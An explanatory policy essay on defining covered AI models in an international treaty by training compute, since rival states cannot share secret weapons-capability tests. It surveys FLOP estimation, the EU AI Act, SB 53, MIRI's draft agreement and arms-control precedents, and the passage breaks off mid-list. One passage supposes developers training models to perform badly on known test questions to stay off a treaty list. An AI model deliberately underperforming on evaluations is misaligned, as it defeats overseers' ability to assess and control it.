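# Defining AI models in a treaty by training compute when capability tests cannot be shared

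## Training compute and the tests that states cannot share

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence needs to define its covered models, the AI models to which its obligations apply. Those obligations might be to report a model to other states, guard it against theft, test it before release, or not train it at all. The governments that sign the treaty need to arrive at the same list of covered models, and each needs a way to check that the others have left nothing off it.

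The most direct way to define the models a treaty covers is by what they can do. Governments worry about models that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, so a treaty could cover any model that gives such help. Identifying these models requires capability tests, which here means tests of how much a model could help a person build or use a weapon. They include benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions; red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model; and uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it.

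A good test of whether a model can help someone build weapons contains information about weapons, so rival states will not show each other their tests. Suppose state A announces that a model from state B reached the danger threshold on A's biological weapons test and therefore belongs on the treaty's list. State B cannot see the questions, judge whether the threshold was fair, or repeat the test. State B may also have its own test, which state A cannot inspect, on which the same model scores well below the threshold. The two governments could then end up with different lists even though they agree that dangerous models should be listed.

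When states cannot share capability tests, a treaty can define the models it covers by an input that outsiders can count. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some draft treaties already rely on it.

### How developers train a model

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides model development into stages, three of which matter for counting compute. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it gains broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model, for instance by training it further on selected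 examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model.

Training compute includes pre-training and post-training but not inference by users. It therefore omits one source of recent gains in capability, which Bengio and colleagues report have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

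The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format developers most often use for training.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive it as follows. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, so four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

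C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published the inputs, which few developers of advanced models do. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, and pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Models with this design (mixture-of-experts models) do arithmetic only with the active parameters, so N is 37 billion:

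6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A single H100 running continuously at its peak speed would need about a century to do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. If N included all 671 billion parameters, the formula would yield about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too much and far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The correct figure is about a third of that threshold.

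The formula omits some of the computation a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25).

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives figures for DeepSeek-V3 of about 2.66 million chip-hours at a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, that would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred from the token formula that the chips had run at about 23% of their peak, so the agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation here. An outsider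 who knew only the chip-hours and peak speed, and assumed the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as typical, would estimate between about 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is wide, but estimating it requires no information about the model's design or training data.

The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP covers pre-training only. Post-training V3 took only about 5,000 of the nearly 2.8 million chip-hours used to train it. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning took about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. This estimate could be too high by a factor of two, because it relies on a guess about how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step.

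Any legal definition also has to settle what counts as training. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. The Commission excludes testing the finished model, exploratory experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. Developers may estimate the total if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

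Some of these choices are open to dispute. Erben and colleagues saw grounds for leaving synthetic data out of the count, because generating it does not itself change the model's parameters and an auditor can hardly tell it from human writing. They acknowledged, though, that the AI Act lists it among the activities that count. Two states writing a treaty would have to debate the same questions, and they could do so openly because the counting rules would not help anyone build a weapon.

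### What a weapons test gives away

Capability tests differ from a FLOP count in this respect, and the sensitive material sits in several parts of the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts the parts of a biological test into those fit for publication, those fit only for trusted networks of agencies, researchers and other developers, and those that should stay private. The sorting is provisional, and the Forum based it on discussions with experts. It still gives a fair idea of where the hazards lie:

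- Questions can name a particular virus or point to a step at which weapons makers tend to get stuck. A complete set amounts to an outline of the attack that the testers have in mind. The Forum would publish a sample question with the hazardous details removed, and would share full descriptions of a threat only within trusted networks, if at all.
- Answer keys hold the solutions. If a question asks why a laboratory procedure failed, the key explains how to make it work.
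- Grading rules separate the parts of an answer that bring someone closer to a weapon from the parts that make no difference. The Forum would keep details of the analysis within trusted networks where they specify capabilities useful for misuse.
- Prompting methods, which specialists call elicitation, are ways of getting the best possible performance out of a model: a particular wording, extra software around the model, additional fine-tuning. They work equally well for someone who wants the weapon. Experts disagree about this item, and many of those the Forum consulted would have published it.
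- Results can expose a weakness. A finding that a certain method gets dangerous help from a certain model is close to being an instruction. The Forum would hold such findings back until the developer has repaired the weakness or a fixed period, such as twelve months, has passed.

The last item means that testers may not know how secret a test is until they have run it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks found through similar work, but those attacks affected no system in use.

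Under a treaty, a state would disclose a test result each time it listed a model because of its capabilities, even if it never shared the test. From that result alone, without knowing the method, a rival could learn that a certain kind of attack is now possible.

### Classified, hazardous and merely private tests

Testers keep tests secret for different reasons, and the reason affects what a state would lose by showing a test to a rival.

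Some tests are classified because they draw on what a government knows about weapons and about other countries' weapons programmes. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article in Time, argue that AI companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand threats from states and terrorist groups. They add that a test for help with pandemic viruses cannot replace tests for other weapons, since making a nerve agent such as sarin involves entirely different technical steps. If they are right, the tests that cover the full range of weapons will depend heavily on government secrets. If a state shared such a test, its rival would learn what the state knows and could guess from the gaps what it does not know.

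Other tests are unclassified but still hazardous. They may be built from published science, but the collection, with its errors corrected and its answers filled in, would save a weapons maker a good deal of work. The Forum's tiers cover this sort of material. Two nuclear-armed governments might learn little from each other's tests of this kind, and both would want to keep the contents from terrorists. The greater danger is a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional holder of the test.

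A third group of tests contains nothing dangerous. Testers keep them private so that the questions do not end up in a model's training data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that overlap between training data and test data artificially inflates scores. Under a treaty, a developer might instead want a low score, to keep its model off the list. A developer that had seen the questions could train its model to do badly on them, so even a harmless test would lose its value if it reached the companies being tested.

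### Sharing tests compared with sharing a compute figure

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues examined where rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on AI safety at tolerable risk. They compared four areas: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, common protocols such as safety frameworks, shared infrastructure such as software and computing clusters, and evaluations, which include capability tests. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judged verification and protocols more suitable for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

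Prompting methods that one state shares for testing can also improve the other state's models. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, markedly improved the performance of language models on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. A numerical test of a dangerous capability can also help anyone trying to build that capability, because they can change the model, run the test again and keep whatever raises the score. For some subjects, such as cyberattack, the partners may have to share sensitive knowledge before they can write the test at all.

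Bucknall and colleagues consider it much safer to attest to the amount of compute in a training run, which they think probably has no bearing on frontier capabilities. They reason that verification mostly confirms a claim already made, whereas an evaluation uncovers something new about a model. A state that proves a run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP tells its rival the size of the run but very little about how to do a better one. They do see a risk that inspectors who visit a data centre to check the claim could learn about its hardware or security systems, and that a rival who helped design the checking method could plant a backdoor in it. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. Under that treaty, countries allowed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

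This comparison rests on argument and examples rather than measurements of the risks, and it concerns joint research more than treaty wording. The reasoning still applies to treaties, because a definition based on capability would require both states to accept the results of the same tests, which is closer cooperation than most of what the paper considers.

Bucknall and colleagues note that many evaluations are not sensitive, and they do not advise against cooperation on evaluations in general. Rivals could work together on testing whether a model produces false or biased content without revealing anything of military value. They also mention early proofs of concept for secure testing environments that keep the test data private, though fully confidential testing would also have to hide the model's weights from the tester. Tests on harmless subjects are of limited use for a treaty about weapons,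 because two governments could share all their bias tests and still disagree about which models belong on the list. Bucknall and colleagues give cyberattack as an example of a sensitive subject, and they name tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a possible source of leaks.

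## The case for defining covered models by training compute

Two governments that cannot run the same weapons test need some other way to arrive at the same list of covered models. The argument for using training compute has five steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. Rival states must be able to apply the treaty's definition separately and reach the same result. This assumes that the treaty gives neither side the last word. A treaty could instead cover every model that either government names. The two would then not have to agree, but each could burden its rival's companies at will.

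2. A definition based on capability therefore requires a common test. This assumes that neither state will accept a result it cannot check for itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider having international inspectors watch while a developer tests its model. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure that the developer was testing the right model, and that much access would create security risks.

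3. Rivals cannot share the tests that matter most, which are those for help with weapons and cyberattacks. This assumes that open tests would miss the most serious dangers, and that the parties really are rivals. Allies share a good deal. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), NATO has a dedicated network for classified information, and the UK's AI Safety Institute gave the United States the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

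4. States can declare training compute, and check each other's figures, without revealing anything about weapons. This assumes that a reliable method of checking exists, which is doubtful for small or hidden data centres, and that inspectors learn little else of value along the way.

5. The treaty should therefore define covered models by training compute. This assumes in addition that compute is a good enough guide to danger. Otherwise two governments could count every operation correctly and agree on a list that omits the models they fear.

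Opponents of a treaty doubt that states can check such figures or that the figures mean much. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that where cheating is hard to detect, formal limits put states that comply at a disadvantage to those that cheat. It adds that it is nearly impossible to count a model's parameters in a way that corresponds to capability. That objection is weaker against compute, because the FLOP count for a model such as DeepSeek-V3 includes only the parameters it uses for each token. The objection about cheating applies to compute as much as to any other limit.

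The scenario of two governments with rival secret tests is also partly hypothetical. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that starts building a classified process for evaluating AI models, focused on cyberattack. The process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to lead it. China has no institution with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. For now, the two countries have no official tests to disagree about, though the US order suggests a move towards more classification.

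No published source appears to make this secrecy argument outright, but some come close. Bucknall and colleagues judged it safer for rivals to attest to compute than to share evaluations, though they were thinking more of joint research than of treaty wording. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks recommends monitoring the computing resources used for training, because data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside. It adds that chips could use cryptography to prove how a developer had used them without disclosing the training process. That would protect a developer's secrets about how to train a model, but the article does not discuss protecting the secrecy of a government's weapons tests.

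### The reasons that advocates give

Advocates of compute thresholds mostly give other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, gives a typical list in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, adapted from Erben and colleagues. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so they are less likely to exceed a threshold by accident. Outsiders can verify compute by monitoring AI chips, which is easier because the chip industry is concentrated. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Compute also correlates with the cost of training.

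MIRI would ideally limit capability itself, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A compute threshold applies before the dangerous model exists. MIRI does not list the secrecy of tests among its reasons for using compute.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a compute threshold, for similar reasons. They also say that capability test scores are hard to interpret. Rewording a prompt can alter a score considerably, and a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Two states that shared all their tests could therefore still disagree about what a score meant.

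The arguments from timing and from secrecy often lead to the same rule, but either could fail while the other held. If researchers learned to predict a model's capabilities accurately before training it, states could limit capability in advance, as MIRI would prefer. But a prediction about weapons would still have to refer to some weapons test, which rivals could not share. If instead confidential testing let each state trust the other's results without seeing the questions, secrecy would no longer be an obstacle, but the results would still arrive only once the model existed.

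The arguments from timing and secrecy also support different obligations. A ban on training needs a line that developers can apply before they start, so the timing argument is enough to justify a line based on compute. An obligation to test a model before release, or to report its dangerous abilities to other states, can wait until training is over, so timing gives little reason to prefer compute for these obligations. A treaty that contained only such obligations would have to justify a compute threshold mainly by the secrecy of the tests, the argument advocates have developed least.

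### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text built on compute is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 with a commentary on each article (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the parties would assume that any developer who exceeds its compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

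The limits on training are as follows:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties ban training.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they ban post-training. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer's government must report the run in advance to an international technical body and give it supervised access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities.
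- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

The parties count operations both in the number format the developer used and as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, then take the higher total, so a developer cannot lower the count by changing formats. A separate article requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored group of chips could break the ban only by running for a very long time.

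The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China, as the initial members of the Executive Council, can each veto these exceptions. Another version of the article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires a two-thirds vote of the council for an exception. In that version, a developer may treat 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval of a reported run, unless the agency asks for more time. These details affect how far the compute figure alone determines whether a run is lawful. Under the November 2025 text, a run of 10^23 FLOP is lawful only if both governments' inspectors consent, and either government can refuse because of a suspicion it will not explain.

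People may keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the ban allows. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so a ban on their use would have been unenforceable, but Scher and colleagues think states could still prevent large modifications. For example, people could keep using DeepSeek-V3, although its pre-training took more than three times the permitted compute. They could not train a new model on that scale. They also could not repeat on V3 the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, because Epoch AI estimates that its first phase alone used about six times the post-training limit.

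Scher and colleagues also make the argument from timing in their commentary. They would prefer to limit capability, but they say no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They add that treaties often use numerical caps because qualitative wording leads to disputes over interpretation, which is close to the first step of the secrecy argument. Their draft fits less well with the claim that states can check compute without revealing much. Inspectors would see the training code and data as well as the total compute, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A government that wanted to reveal only the size of its training runs would need a much narrower inspection clause.

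### Why the limits lie below current models

When MIRI published the draft, it believed that the most advanced models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cared about. It still set the ban's threshold below them, at a level where a training run costs around a million dollars.

MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research by itself. Researchers do have scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate compute to a model's error in predicting text. These formulas can forecast how much the error will fall, but someone still has to work out what that means for a real task. They also assume that methods and data stay constant, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

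There are two other reasons for a lower limit. Companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices with biological and chemical weapons, so the dangerous level might be near. MIRI also expected any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and by then better training methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The draft restricts research into such methods to slow further improvement after the agreement takes effect.

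MIRI accepts two drawbacks of a low limit. It blocks some useful models that would have done no harm, and it is harder to enforce, since inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24. MIRI chose to give ease of monitoring little weight. It describes its figures as a best guess and expects negotiators to change them.

MIRI's guess was about how much compute is very unlikely to produce superintelligence. A treaty on weapons would need an estimate of how much is unlikely to produce a model that helps someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, and that amount could well be different.

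### Thresholds in eight proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds: MIRI's draft, a plan for a global "pause button" (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The other four (Wasil et al., 2024; Harack et al., 2025; Baker et al., 2025; Scher and Thiergart) focus on verification methods and do not specify a threshold. Some proposals also limit the speed of computing facilities, measured in FLOP/s.

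| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Post-training | Ban above this speed (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above this speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22 | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 | 10^17 |
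| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| Wasil and colleagues | None | None | None | None | None |
| Harack and colleagues | None | None | None | None | None |
| Baker and colleagues | None | None | None | None | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | None | None | None | None | None |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice between them would affect whether developers could train new models with as much compute as some already in use. Training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) would break MIRI's ban but stay within Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit, and it would not need a licence under the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. A new model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (about 4 × 10^25 FLOP) would be banned under the first two proposals and need a licence under the other two.

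The choice of threshold also affects how hard the treaty is to police. Ten thousand H100s at full rated speed would take about 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP but more than three years to reach 10^27. A state with one hidden facility of that size could therefore break the lower limit quickly, and Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders might fail to find such a facility.

The proposed thresholds differ partly because their proponents have different aims and tolerate different levels of risk. MIRI wants to stop the frontier from advancing and leaves a margin for better methods, whereas a ban at 10^27 FLOP would let developers train models far above MIRI's limit. But the history of the proposals suggests that estimates of danger have only loosely determined the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in earlier proposals. The lowest came from a treaty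 that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023. Two years later, Miotti and other co-authors put the threshold for a licence at 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times higher. Training methods improved in the meantime, so the same amount of compute produced more capable models, and a threshold tied to a fixed level of danger should have fallen. The later threshold probably depended more on the size of the models that companies had already trained, and on what governments might accept, than on estimates of danger.

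Supporters of compute thresholds agree on the unit but disagree widely on the amount. This disagreement is a bigger problem for the assumption that compute is a good enough guide to danger than for the secrecy argument. Rivals can apply a definition in the same way whether the threshold is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. Governments would also have to settle the number only when they signed or revised the treaty, while a dispute about secret tests could return with every new model. But if one of these bans is about right for a treaty on weapons, another is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and negotiators cannot tell which from FLOP counts alone. They would need to know what models of each size can do, and for weapons that knowledge comes largely from the secret tests.

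### Counting missiles in place of warheads

States have previously agreed to count what they could observe in place of what they would not show each other. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, explain that nuclear treaties have concentrated on missiles and bombers because these are relatively easy to observe. Verifying warheads directly would require intrusive access, which nuclear states resist for security reasons. Researchers are still looking for ways to confirm that an object is a real warhead without exposing its design, the problem addressed in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

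The clearest precedent is START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Its text, in the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, allows each side 6,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side counted the other's missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers instead of the warheads themselves. They assumed that every working launcher held a missile and that every missile of a given type carried the same "attributed" number of warheads, which they recorded in a shared database. If the attributed number for a missile type was ten, fifty silos for that type counted as 500 warheads, whatever was inside them.

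The United States and the Soviet Union knew that the warhead totals under START I were wrong. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to twenty. Its Soviet counterpart usually counted as eight and could carry up to sixteen. If a state removed a missile from its silo, the silo still counted as full until the state dug it out or blew it up. The Congressional Research Service cites 50 American silos that held no missiles after 2005 but still counted under the treaty. The parties accepted these errors because both could apply the counting rules and neither had to open a warhead. A compute threshold would also misjudge individual models, but the START I precedent suggests that rivals can accept such errors.

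The comparison fails on how the attributed number was set. In most cases it was the largest number of warheads with which the owner had tested that type of missile, and both sides could follow the tests. The treaty required states to broadcast the measurements from each test flight, unencrypted except for a small yearly quota of flights. Inspectors could then examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carried more re-entry vehicles (the cones that hold the warheads) than its attributed number. Each government could therefore check for itself how many warheads a missile represented. The AI equivalent would be a figure for how much dangerous capability a given amount of training compute yields, and to find it, states would have to run the weapons tests that they are hiding from each other.

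The relation between missiles and warheads was also stable, because a missile can lift only so much and START I forbade the parties to raise the number of warheads attributed to a missile type. But the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute increases whenever they find a better training method. A state could keep every training run under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for five years and still end up with far more dangerous models.

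Arms control also involved a different kind of secret. The two sides hid the designs of their warheads, but both knew that warheads were dangerous, so they only needed to know how many there were. With AI models, the secret capability tests are needed to establish whether a model is dangerous at all.

The United States and Russia later moved away from attribution where they could. Under New START, which they signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, each side declared the actual number of warheads on its deployed missiles. Up to ten times a year, the other side could send inspectors to a base, where they received a list of the warheads on each missile and picked one missile at random to check. The treaty still counted each bomber as carrying one warhead. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors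 would have found no warheads to count.

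## The case for using compute only as a first filter

Under the proposed bans, the FLOP count determines what a developer may do. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a compute threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. The paper is about domestic law, where one regulator can demand to see the test results. No regulator has that power over rival states, so a treaty cannot simply copy the scheme.

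Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, which usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous, but each of these links is imperfect. The two conclude that crude measures should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while duties that are burdensome or hard to reverse should depend on a more direct measure of risk, such as a capability test. A developer above the threshold might have to notify the government, evaluate the model and take precautions that it can drop if the model turns out to be harmless.

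Capability tests make a poor first filter because someone has to run them on every model and the results come late. Regulators in other fields also start with a measure that is easy to obtain early. Heim and Koessler's examples include the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. The number of users is a poor guide to how harmful a platform is, but it helps the regulator decide where to look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likewise treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and adds that any law using one needs a way to update the threshold.

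### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Capability tests are also an indirect measure, since people ultimately care about harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore distinguishes three kinds of threshold and gives each a different function.

A compute threshold selects models for scrutiny. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safety measures before going ahead with training or release. A risk threshold directly sets how much harm is acceptable, as a combination of likelihood and severity. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, the threshold might limit the increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon.

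Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for risk thresholds to decide everything, as they should in theory, and developers would have a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Experts would first agree on an acceptable risk, then map the steps an attacker could take to cause a given harm, and then work out how much help from a model would push the risk over the limit. That amount of help becomes the capability threshold.

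Two rival governments could write a risk threshold into a treaty as openly as a compute threshold. But to turn that risk threshold into a capability threshold together, they would have to discuss the same weapons-making details they are protecting by keeping their tests secret. Each government would probably do this step alone, and the two could derive quite different tests from the same agreed risk.

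### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most complete example of a compute filter in law. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning a broadly useful model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Developers of models in this class have extra duties. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

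According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold that triggers the presumption, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since companies allocate computing time well in advance.

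The developer may then try to rebut the presumption, but it must prove that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It cannot rely on safety measures, because they do not change whether the model itself is dangerous. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also correct errors in the other direction by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the quality of its training data and its number of users. A panel of scientists can prompt a designation, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can amend the threshold itself by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold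 a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

In 2026 EU legislators postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information.

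The Commission needs a filter partly because it has few people to test models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. As signed in September 2025, the law requires every developer of such a model to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities.

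SB 53 therefore also works in two steps, but the developer controls the second. California does not run the tests or set the capability thresholds. It relies on publication, whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements about risk. The law has no procedure like the EU's for excusing a model above the threshold or adding one below it. Instead, a state agency reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature.

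The United States had a federal compute filter from October 2023 to January 2025. President Biden's executive order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share their red-teaming results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

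### Counting modified models

A filter also needs a rule for models that one company trains and another modifies. In the EU, further training by the original developer counts towards the model's compute total. A different company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified one is too.

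Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. In the EU, the second company would normally have no new duties, because it added only 22% of the original compute. SB 53, as worded, counts the original run together with later modifications, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the second company has a covered model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have made it a separate covered model under that bill.

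Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that scaling laws are based on pre-training compute, that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute and, in the largest typical case, about 14%. Those figures date from 2024 and are outdated. For DeepSeek-R1, the first phase of reinforcement learning alone is estimated to have used nearly a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Heim and Koessler also cite evidence that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

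The EU's one-third rule would also have missed R1 if a company other than DeepSeek had made it from V3. This gap may be tolerable in domestic law, because the regulator can still designate the modified model. Under a treaty with the same rule, a state could take a rival's published model, give it the training that matters most for weapons, and declare nothing. Counting all training from the original run onwards, as SB 53 appears to do, would close this gap for models near or above the threshold.

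### One model under a two-step treaty

Suppose that two rival states sign a treaty with a filter at 10^25 FLOP, and that a developer in state B plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With 20,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take about ten weeks. The treaty might work as follows:

1. Before training begins, state B declares the planned compute, the dates and the location to state A.
2. During training, the developer protects the model against theft, and state A checks that the run is the declared size.
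3. After training, state B's own testing institute runs secret tests for help with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons.
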